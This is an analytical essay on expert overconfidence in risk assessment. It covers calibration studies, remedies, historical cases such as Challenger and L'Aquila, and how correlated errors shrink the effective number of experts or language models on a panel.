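Lack of feedback might explain why people stay overconfident, but not why their ranges start out too narrow. One explanation, developed by Peter Juslin and his colleagues, is that people think of too few cases. Suppose an engineer remembers how many valve errors four similar plants had last year. For a fifth plant, she gives a range from the lowest of the four numbers to the highest. If all five plants are alike apart from luck, each is equally likely to have the lowest number and equally likely to have the highest. The fifth plant therefore falls outside her range two times in five. With n remembered plants, the hit rate is

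(n − 1) / (n + 1)

which is 50% for three plants and 60% for four. She would have to remember 19 plants to reach 90%. Nothing is wrong with her memories in this example. Her mistake is to assume that a few cases vary as much as all cases do.

Suppose somebody else names a range and asks how likely the fifth plant is to fall within it. She can answer with the share of her remembered plants that fall within it. That share is right on average, however few plants she remembers. If the explanation is correct, people should be overconfident when they produce ranges and much less so when they judge ranges that others supply. Experiments have found this pattern, according to the evidence summarized in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a model of the same type.

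Random error in setting the limits would also lower the hit rate. A person's 90% ranges might be the right width on average, but with half of them 50% too narrow and the other half 50% too wide. If her errors follow a normal curve, the narrow ranges contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%. Her overall hit rate is 79% instead of 90%, because widening a range raises its hit rate less than narrowing it by the same amount lowers it. In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman separated this effect from a systematic tendency to set ranges too narrow. They found that random error contributed, but that the systematic tendency was the main cause, with ranges sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. Under a normal curve, ranges that narrow would contain the truth about 49% of the time, close to the usual result in such tests.

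Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster suggested a less damning explanation, that people narrow their ranges to be useful. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with two estimates of a house's price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second range includes the price, but many buyers would still prefer the first. The philosopher Mandelkern and a co-author argue that asking for a range invites people to trade accuracy for precision.

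In the studies that McKenzie and his co-authors review, people were asked how many of their ranges contained the truth, and their estimates fell between the level requested and the rate they actually achieved. So they seem to know that their 90% ranges contain the truth less than 90% of the time, but still think the ranges are better than they are. If they were giving up accuracy entirely knowingly, their estimates should have matched the actual rate. A wish to be informative therefore probably explains only some of the narrowness, and an analyst who receives such ranges has the same problem whatever the motive.

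Gerd Gigerenzer, Juslin and others have explained how trick questions could create some of the overconfidence. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by asking which has a top football team, and this rule works for 80% of all pairs. If she says she is 80% confident each time, she is well calibrated. But she will look overconfident if the quiz-setter likes surprising answers and picks too many pairs for which the rule fails. This may well have inflated the figures for the security officials, because their survey did not draw its statements at random from a defined field.

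This criticism works best for questions with two possible answers. It can't explain why the same questions produce more overconfidence when people come up with their own ranges than when they judge ranges given to them. It also doesn't fit the pandemic forecasts, because the number of deaths was not a trick question in April 2020.

### Remedies

The corrections in the previous section adjust an expert's numbers after she has given them. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical fix will work consistently but thinks some psychological ones might help a lot, though he says he doesn't know this literature well. The main psychological fixes have had uneven results.

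| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question into parts | Hit rate, 90% ranges | 30–35% | 30–35% |
| Four-step format | Hit rate, 80% ranges | – | 68% |
| Full set of bins: temperature, Pittsburgh | Hit rate, 90% ranges | 74% | 88% |
| Full set of bins: temperature, Washington | Hit rate, 90% ranges | 29% | 74% |
| Full set of bins: years of US elections | Hit rate, 90% ranges | 54% | 77% |
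| Two-minute warning | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.291 | 0.274 |

Splitting a question into parts is often called Fermi estimation. To estimate a country's valve errors, one might multiply the number of plants by the valve operations per plant and the errors per operation. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports an experiment in which both this method and asking people to consider why their first answer might be wrong made almost no difference to the hit rate. The method may still improve the best guess, but an analyst shouldn't expect it to produce ranges that contain the true value as often as claimed.

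In the four-step format, which Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues published in 2010, the expert gives a lowest realistic value, a highest one and a best guess, and then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. She is not asked for a 90% range. If she answers 4, 13 and 7 valve errors, with 60% confidence, an analyst who wants an 80% range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives 3 to 15. The format relies on the finding that people are better at judging how likely a given range is to contain the truth than at producing a range for a set level of confidence.

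Speirs-Bridge's team tested the four-step format on 79 experts in public health and ecology. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than most of the hit rates above. In two of the three studies, the team also asked for an 80% range directly, and the four steps did better by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, though with a wide margin of error. The result is more relevant to risk analysis than most because the participants were working experts answering questions from their own fields. Protocols for consulting experts have since adopted the format, according to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*.

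The most striking numbers in the table come from a method called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided all possible answers into bins, such as temperatures of 40–49°F and 50–59°F, and asked participants to give each bin a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. The researchers then built a 90% range by starting at the most likely bin and adding its neighbours. These ranges contained the true answer more often because they were wider, and their midpoints were no closer to the truth. People who had used the bins also gave wider ranges when later asked in the ordinary way, about five years wider in the election test. The two temperature tests are weaker evidence than they look, because everyone was predicting the weather in one city over a few days and a single cold spell could have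 changed everybody's result.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the form itself was widening the ranges, because people who see nine bins may feel that they ought to put something in most of them. In ten preregistered studies, online participants predicted outcomes such as football scores, and some of them filled in a full set of bins. Everyone then answered the same questions about their confidence, such as how likely their best guess was to be within five points of the result. Filling in the bins usually made people more confident. In two studies of basketball games, it raised the stated chance of being right by about five percentage points, though participants were already overconfident without it.

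The likely reason is that most people put most of the probability near their first guess, and seeing it there reassured them. The suspicion about the form also gained support, because more than 60% of the participants who first ticked the bins that might contain the answer later gave some probability to a bin they had not ticked. Hu and Simmons also failed to reproduce the effect on later ranges. They tested only laypeople, so experts could react differently.

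The two sets of results are compatible, because ranges calculated from bins were usually wider than directly stated ones in Hu and Simmons's data too. A wider range contains the true value more often, even if the expert filled in the outer bins only because they felt obliged to. An analyst who needs numbers for a fault tree can therefore benefit from using bins. But the width of the range depends partly on how she draws the bins, since Haran and colleagues got wider ranges from coarser ones. The expert who filled them in may also speak with more confidence at the next meeting than before.

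Training aims to change the expert herself. Besides the two-minute warning, Friedman cites a course of six videos that improved intelligence analysts' accuracy and an hour of online training in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. The hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of forecasting, so its benefit lasted. The two-minute warning improved scores by about 6%, but on a test taken immediately afterwards.

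None of these trials gave professionals years of daily feedback on the thing they predict, as weather forecasters get. An engineer who assesses dam failures can't get such feedback. The nearest substitute would be practice at predicting river levels or repair times, where the results are known within weeks.

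## Risk assessments later checked against events

Practice on river levels can't show whether an engineer's estimate for the dam was good. Checking that means waiting for events and comparing them with what the experts wrote beforehand. When an estimate looks bad in hindsight, usually at least one of three things has gone wrong: the range was narrower than the expert's knowledge justified, the model behind it left something out, like the blocked pipe missing from the tank's fault tree, or the estimate lost some of its stated uncertainty before it reached the person deciding, as when the plant manager copied only the midpoint into his spreadsheet.

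These faults overlap. An expert who suspects that her model is incomplete should widen her range to allow for it, so an omission often shows up as a narrow range. But the faults need different remedies. Training experts in calibration, for example, will not help if a press office removes the range.

### A road embankment and the speed of light

Engineers planning a highway across the tidal marshes north of Boston piled fill onto soft clay until the embankment collapsed. Beforehand, Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven experts how much more fill it would take. The experts had geological data, test drillings and earlier measurements from the site to use in their own computer models. The embankment collapsed after another 18.7 feet. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) reports that none of the seven had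 the true value inside the range they gave a 50% chance. Four also missed it with their much wider outer ranges. Seven calibrated experts with unrelated errors would all miss at the 50% level only once in 128 tries, but these seven worked from the same data, so their errors were probably related.

These experts gave their ranges directly to the people who scored them, so the errors were not introduced by an intermediary. The ranges were too narrow, probably because each expert allowed for uncertainty within a chosen model but not much for the chance that the model was wrong. The engineers meant the embankment to fail, so no driver depended on the predictions, but designers of ordinary embankments rely on the same kind of calculation.

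Physicists publish their measurements with error bars, which makes them easy to check. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old published values of the speed of light and other constants with modern ones. If the errors follow a normal curve, one can convert the error bars into 98% ranges, which should miss the true value 2% of the time. In the six sets of estimates that Winkler and colleagues list, the ranges missed about 10% of the time, or about 20% if the largest set is left out.

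In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The modern value is 16 kilometres per second higher. Other physicists relied on such figures in their calculations, as did surveyors who measured distances by timing radio pulses. Birge's value made the surveyors' distances about five metres too short per hundred kilometres.

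Error bars of this kind mostly reflected the scatter among repeated readings. A fault in the apparatus that shifts every reading the same way doesn't add to the scatter, so the error bars didn't account for it. Physicists gave ranges that were too narrow even though they had good instruments and no public to reassure.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the NRC published the first large probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team used much larger fault trees than the one for the tank and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Freudenburg and Pastor (1992), in *Public Responses to Technological Risks*, recall the study's best-known conclusion, that a nuclear plant was less likely than a falling meteorite to kill the average citizen. Many risk assessors relied on the study as proof that public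 worry about reactors had little to do with the actual danger.

The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but was certain that the stated error bounds were too narrow, generally by a large margin. It blamed limited data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause.

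The tank example shows the last problem. If its two pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.002. If the backup fails only when the main pump does, the chance is 0.02. Rasmussen's team often didn't know where the true value lay between two such limits, so it used their geometric mean, here √(0.002 × 0.02), or about 0.006. That is a guess, and Lewis's group saw no good justification for it, but in a large fault tree it looks like any other number.

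Lewis's group also found that the executive summary described the study poorly and was easy to misuse in arguments about reactor safety. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

By then, American power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000, the chance of a melted core in that time was about 2%. At the study's own upper bound of roughly 1 in 3,000, it was about 12%. The accident was therefore unlikely on the study's figures, but it did not refute them. Freudenburg and Pastor also cite a more damaging check, second-hand from the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a critic of such studies. In that check, every value from operating experience fell outside the study's 90% intervals, which is stronger evidence against the ranges than against the method.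 Lewis's group considered the method a real advance. Rasmussen's team had also warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than the giant pipe break that regulators worried about. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

### The space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

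Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was about 22% on the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 on the managers'. The loss was therefore nearly 900 times more likely on the engineers' estimate, though a single loss in 25 flights doesn't prove either estimate wrong. The shuttle's whole record, two losses in 135 flights, makes the managers' estimate untenable. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic, since NASA later put the risk on the early flights at around 1 in 10.

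The managers' estimate had no range, and no record or model could support it. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, quote Feynman's complaint that "engineering judgement" at NASA just meant making numbers up, but add that he did trust engineering analysis. Managers also drew the wrong lesson from earlier flights. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and because those shuttles came home, people began to treat the damage as acceptable.

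Communication of the risk also failed. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, because no shuttle had launched with its seals below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection. Those officials and the seven crew members therefore relied on an assessment that left out the main reservation.

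Strigini suggests that when experts disagree about a risk, the pessimist is worth listening to, because an engineer who expects a system to fall short of its target has probably seen similar systems fall short. Someone who puts the risk of a launch at 1 in 100,000 can't draw on similar experience, because nobody has seen enough launches to recognise a risk that low.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

Small tremors had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a panel of scientists met there with civil protection officials on 31 March 2009. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi called a large earthquake unlikely in the short term but said that nobody could rule it out. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, had told a television reporter that the scientific community saw no danger, because the tremors were releasing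 energy. He also agreed with the reporter that people could relax over a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people.

Relatives later testified that families who used to leave their houses after a strong tremor had stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance.

What Boschi said is compatible with what happened, because a swarm of tremors can multiply the short-term chance of a large earthquake many times and still leave it at around 1% or less. In his interview, the official said "no danger" rather than "unlikely", and he supported it with a bad physical argument. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take nearly 3,000 tremors of magnitude 4 to release as much as the earthquake did. The interview came before the meeting, so it can't have been a garbled account of it, and the official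 seems to have already known what he wanted the experts to say.

In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge thought their risk analysis had been superficial. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. The final rulings roughly match the distinction between the assessment and the message, though courts decide guilt, not the quality of a forecast. One can still fault the scientists for not publicly correcting the interview.

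### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI or pandemics. They estimated the chance of various catastrophes by 2100 and also answered questions that would come due sooner. In 2025 the institute scored the early questions. On AI, the participants had given these probabilities to what then happened:

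| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecasts hold up fairly well, since a 25% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens. The superforecasters' are harder to defend. Still, as with the pandemic questions, the four rows are related and count as closer to one surprise than to four. The progress that forecasters underestimated has also continued, with AI moving from school competitions to research mathematics. The most likely fault is in their model of AI progress. Many presumably projected the pace of earlier years and left out how much money and computing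 power companies were about to add. This is a guess, but the participants were not simply pessimistic about technology, since they expected too much progress on some climate technologies.

Nobody had to make a decision with these benchmark forecasts, but people did use the long-run estimates. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Journalists and commentators quoted the lower figure as a reason not to worry, usually without mentioning how widely individual answers varied. The institute found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The missed benchmarks therefore don't show that 0.38% is too low, but they weaken one argument for trusting it, that superforecasters' good record on other subjects should carry over to AI.

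### Judgement inside official figures

In *Nothing Recedes Like Success* (1992), the sociologist William Freudenburg argues that official risk assessments leave things out in a predictable way. Assessors count individual workers' mistakes but mostly ignore what organisations do over the years. Staff stop paying attention after a long quiet period, especially in jobs that consist of watching a machine run itself. Outsiders can also interfere. At Love Canal in New York State, a chemical company filled a trench with waste, covered it with clay and handed the land to the school district for a dollar. Builders later dug into the area, which may have let in the water that carried the chemicals into people's homes. Freudenburg thinks assessors' errors come from what they omit. He doesn't accuse them of bias, and thinks most try to err on the side of caution.

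Omissions of this kind matter most when the official figure is tiny. Suppose an assessor puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million, assuming proper maintenance. If there is a 1% chance that the operator neglects maintenance, which raises the risk to one in a thousand, the total is about 11 in a million. That is eleven times the official figure, and nearly all of it comes from the neglect that the assessor left out. The same omission would barely change the total for the tank, whose risk is 0.003.

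Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, objects to calling experts' figures "actual risk" and the public's figures "perceived risk", because both depend on judgements that the data don't settle. In 1987, for instance, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that formaldehyde in pressed wood could give 2 in 10,000 exposed people cancer over ten years. Experts at Harvard called the estimate premature, and others, including scientists at the American Cancer Society, thought it was too low.

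A European exercise that Winkler and colleagues describe shows how much such choices can matter. Eight teams estimated the chance that one reactor's backup water system would fail, and their highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. After they compared notes but kept their own fault trees, the ratio rose to 36. It fell to 9 when they used a shared fault tree, and to nearly 1 when they also used shared data. A client who saw only the last round would not have known that the teams had ever disagreed, and Winkler and colleagues point out that they could all have agreed on a wrong number.

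Shrader-Frechette's main example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste. Shrader-Frechette (1992), in *Risk Estimation and Expert Judgment*, notes that the department's 1992 evaluation reached favourable findings on every feature of the site. These findings rested on experts' unstated judgement that studies lasting months or a few years could support predictions for 10,000 years. The department's own 14 peer reviewers warned that standard statistical methods could not quantify the uncertainty about future volcanoes and earthquakes. Even a well-calibrated geologist could not have corrected the way the department framed the question. According to Shrader-Frechette (1995), in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*, the assessors had to find the site either suitable or unsuitable, with no option to say that they didn't know yet, and failure to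 prove it unsuitable counted as suitable.

The public also gets risks wrong. Shrader-Frechette concedes that laypeople typically overestimate many technological hazards, and laypeople did far worse than experts in the pandemic forecasts. Critics can also make mistakes, as she does when she writes that a disruptive earthquake or eruption with a yearly chance of one in a million would be "virtually certain" during the repository's lifetime. The chance is about 1% over 10,000 years, and even over a million years it is 63%.

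She answers that laypeople who call something a high risk may be objecting that nobody asked their consent, or that they bear the harm while others get the benefit. In that case they haven't misjudged the probability. This seems right, and it is a good reason to give them a say in the decision. But it doesn't supply a better number for the fault tree, where the expert's figure is still the best place to start, with a wider range than the expert gives it.

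### Whether safety experts estimate better than others

Rae and Alexander looked for evidence that safety experts estimate the risk of major accidents more accurately than other people, and found none. An earlier review by Gene Rowe and George Wright covered eight studies that compared experts' judgements of risk with laypeople's. The studies found that the two groups gave different answers, but none measured accuracy. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some experts must have been wrong.

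Experts' skill at assessing risk is mostly untested rather than disproved, because the events are too rare. Rae and Alexander note that the target failure rates in standards for safety-critical systems are too low for anyone to demonstrate, even at the least demanding level. An expert who signs off such a figure is in practice endorsing the design and the care taken over it. Rae and Alexander accept that experts have an edge where a few well-understood physical causes decide the outcome, as in the spread of a fire or the load on a structure. The embankment was roughly that kind of problem, so the edge may not extend to knowing how wide a range to give.

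Case reports can't fill this gap, because people rarely go back to check sound estimates, like those for the dams that held. Winkler and colleagues mention an exception, which compared experts' estimates of average maintenance times at nuclear plants with the plants' records. In 11 of 12 cases the estimate was within a factor of four, and in nine it was too long, which is the cautious direction. But the experts understated how much the times varied between plants.

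A single accident can also make a good estimate look wrong. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident each year, and each plant's assessor has said so. About one plant a year will have an accident, and reporters will find that an expert had correctly called it very unlikely.

Collecting every assessment before the outcome is known and scoring them together would avoid both problems. If the true risk at those 1,000 plants were ten times what the assessors said, about ten accidents would happen in the first year instead of one, and the error would be obvious. Few industries have that many similar plants, and a regulator would have to be willing to publish the result.

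Rae and Alexander would prefer experts to describe risks rather than quantify them, by setting out the causes, safeguards and strength of the evidence. That would reveal more of the hidden judgement, and a description is harder to copy into a spreadsheet without its caveats. But nobody can score a description against events, so it would be even harder to find out which experts to trust.

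## When experts, or models, share the same errors

The seven engineers who misjudged the embankment near Boston worked from the same drillings and site measurements. An eighth engineer with the same data would probably have added little. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of experts with correlated errors provides only as much information as a smaller group of independent experts, often a much smaller one.

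### The effective number of experts

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Each expert's error averages zero over many questions and has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The analyst averages the n estimates. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, and here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has an error variance of

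[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent experts has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation ρ between experts' errors is 0, all n experts count in full, and if ρ is 1, together they are worth only one. For any positive ρ, the group is never worth more than 1/ρ independent experts, however large it gets. Each expert's error, with variance σ², has a part that everyone shares, with variance ρσ², and a part that is the expert's own. Averaging shrinks the individual parts towards zero but doesn't reduce the shared part.

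In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) reports an average panel size of 11 experts in his database and a correlation of 0.39 between experts on the larger panels. With that correlation, 11 experts are worth 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. A hundred would be worth 2.5, and no number of them would be worth more than about 2.6.

An analyst who treats these experts as independent will give a range that is much too narrow. Say each engineer's estimate of a country's valve errors is typically off by 10 (the standard deviation), and errors follow a normal curve:

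| Engineers | Effective number | 90% range, treated as independent | Correct 90% range | Hit rate of the first range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±16 | ±16 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.0 | ±7.4 | ±12 | 70% |
| 11 | 2.2 | ±5.0 | ±11 | 54% |
| 100 | 2.5 | ±1.6 | ±10 | 21% |

Every engineer in this table is perfectly calibrated. The overconfidence comes entirely from how the analyst combined their judgements, and it gets worse as the panel grows. Formulas that treat each expert as independent evidence produce this error, and a manager who thinks that 11 people can't all be wrong makes it too. Averaging the experts' probabilities, as the classical model does, avoids it because averaging identical distributions doesn't make them narrower.

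The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation and that the analyst knows what it is. It also misses constant bias. If all 11 engineers always guess ten too low, the correlation is unaffected, because it depends only on how each expert's errors vary around their own average. The formula also requires the errors to have a stable variance, which real errors may not have. When Cooke averaged more and more of his experts' percentage errors, the average never stabilised, because larger and larger errors kept appearing. His 0.39 is a correlation between percentiles, which avoids that problem but makes 2.2 a rough figure.

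### Why experts make the same mistakes

Experts in one field tend to take similar courses, read the same journals and use the same statistical methods. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) built a model to find out which kind of overlap contributes most to the correlation between experts' judgements. Each expert in the model reports a weighted average of several cues, plus some random error. An expert judging valve errors at a plant, for example, might use the plant's age, staffing and training records as cues. Two experts' judgements can be similar because they weight the cues alike, or because the cues themselves tend to support the same judgement.

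The correlation between the cues had the larger effect in most of the cases Broomell and Budescu examined. Suppose two engineers use the same eight cues but rank their importance in unrelated orders, and each makes small random errors. By Broomell and Budescu's formula, their estimates have a correlation of 0.71 if the cues are unrelated to one another, and 0.87 if the cues have a correlation of 0.5. If the engineers also agreed perfectly on the ranking, the correlation between their estimates would rise only to 0.90. So two experts can disagree about what matters and still give nearly the same answer, because they are reading the same file. If the file is misleading, for instance because older plants under-report their errors, they will go wrong together.

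A client who wants less correlated experts should therefore look for people who use different evidence. Choosing people who interpret the same evidence differently helps less than one might expect. Erratic experts are also less correlated, but Broomell and Budescu note that nobody would choose an expert for being erratic.

In a test of the model, 16 fantasy-baseball players valued unnamed professional players from four or five statistics. The average correlation between their valuations ranged from 0.61 in the group given the least related statistics to 0.88 in the group given the most related. The model's predictions were within 0.08 of the actual average in every group, though each group had only a handful of people.

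### Correlated opinions and correlated errors

Those correlations measure how similar the experts' opinions were. The effective number of experts depends on how similar their errors are, and the two can be very different.

Suppose the number of valve errors varies between plants with a standard deviation of 30, and 11 engineers estimate it with unrelated errors that have a standard deviation of 10. Each engineer's estimates have a variance of 900 + 100, where the 900 comes from real differences between plants. Because all the engineers track those differences well, their estimates have a correlation of 0.9. Their errors have a correlation of zero, so they count as 11 independent experts, but an analyst who put 0.9 into the formula instead of zero would count them as 1.1.

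Broomell and Budescu come close to this mistake. They cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between physicians' opinions, and of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and suggest that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. This is right if the aim is a higher correlation with the truth, which can't rise much when each expert's judgements already correlate highly with it. In the example, averaging 11 engineers' judgements instead of using one raises the correlation only from 0.95 to 0.995. But it also cuts the error variance to an eleventh, which matters a great deal to somebody setting a safety margin.

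According to the study, accuracy alone mostly can't explain why experts agree. Their valuations of baseball players had an average correlation of 0.66 with the players' actual worth. If their errors had been unrelated, the valuations would have had a correlation of about 0.66², or 0.44, with one another. The actual correlations were 0.61 to 0.88, so the experts shared mistakes as well as knowledge.

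### Shared errors on real panels

Cooke measured shared errors in the 40 panels in his database that had at least ten experts and ten calibration questions, a total of 698 experts and 10,189 forecasts. For each forecast, he worked out where the true value fell in the expert's distribution. If an expert gave an 80% chance to values below the true one, for example, the truth was at her 80th percentile. When the truth was high in one expert's distribution, it tended to be high in her colleagues' distributions too, with an average correlation of 0.39.

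The experts shared errors mostly in their central estimates. Their medians fell on the same side of the truth much more often than independent guesses would. Whether a 90% range contained the truth depended less on the question and more on the individual expert. Cooke calls the clustering moderate, but it affects the kind of error that people hope to remove by averaging.

Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Panels whose medians fell on the same side of the truth tended to have lower accuracy scores but smaller percentage errors. The pattern was clearest in the experts' ranges. On panels that were accurate overall, the experts whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' scored best, while on inaccurate panels the experts who differed from their colleagues did better. Over all 40 panels the two effects nearly cancelled, leaving an average correlation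 of −0.08 between agreement and accuracy. As Cooke says, this is hardly surprising, but it means a client who knows only that her experts agree can't tell whether her panel is accurate. She can't even calculate his measures of agreement for her own questions, because they require the true values.

His advice is to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". Lin and Huang (2012), in *Effects of overconfidence and dependence on aggregated probability judgments*, are more worried about shared errors. They found that high dependence between experts harmed the calibration of performance-weighted combinations more than that of equal-weighted ones, and they suggest equal weights for such panels. Overconfident experts also produced overconfident combinations under both methods. Wilson objects more fundamentally to methods that assume experts are independent. This is a reason to estimate the correlation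 between experts and build it into the combination, as Clemen and Winkler do.

Lin and Huang removed one question at a time, a test that Colson and Cooke showed to be unfair to performance weights, so the gap they found may be too large. But their advice fits Cooke's own data. If experts share a wrong central estimate but differ in how wide their ranges are, equal weighting still gives weight to the wide ranges, which are the most likely to contain the true value. Including the correlation in the model is attractive in principle, but ten calibration questions are too few to estimate it precisely. If two experts' errors show a correlation of 0.39 over ten questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. An analyst would do better to try several values and see how much the combined range changes.

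### Language models as a panel

Studies of shared errors among language models can use far more questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

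Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The few mistakes that better models still make seem to be ones that other good models make too.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. A tempting wrong option would attract people as well, and if the answer key is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The agreement still matters to users, whose own questions may be just as misleading.

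*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent models. The correlation is almost exactly Cooke's figure for human experts, but the two figures measure different things and the match is probably a coincidence.

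The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been unrelated. The vote was still more reliable when the models agreed than when they disagreed, when it was right only 63% of the time.

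Kohli tried several remedies, with little success. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the effective number to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Weighting the models by accuracy barely helped. He estimates that panels of human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, though this comparison favours people because the annotators' own majority defined the right answers.

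Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested the legal knowledge of 15 models with 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best model scored 0.905.

The vote would have ranked fifth among the models, well above their average of about 0.75. If the errors had been unrelated, a vote of 15 such models would have scored about 0.98. Shared errors only partly explain why the vote did not do better, because the weaker models could also outvote the stronger ones. Voting therefore helps a client who doesn't know which model is best, but a client who has seen the test results would do better to use the best one.

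Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they conclude that the group "knows" the answers but that voting can't recover them. That credits the group with too much, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

Voting can still beat the best model when models share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions outperformed every member, although the 21 were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. An effective number this low means that most of the votes are redundant, but the rest can be enough to beat the best member, depending on how good that member is.

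Pairwise correlations also don't show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions, and each pair has exactly one miss in common. If the shared miss is the same question for every pair, all three models fail on it, but if it is a different question for each pair, at least one model is right on each question. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore argues that users should measure how often every model fails at once, because no vote among the models can produce the right answer to those questions. In his test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 17, more than twice as many as their pairwise correlations implied.

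How often models fail together also depends on the form of the question. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the options and asked the same questions again, there were ten that no model answered correctly. Without the options, the questions were harder and lucky guesses were rare. Risk analysts mostly ask open questions, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models will fail together in analysts' work.

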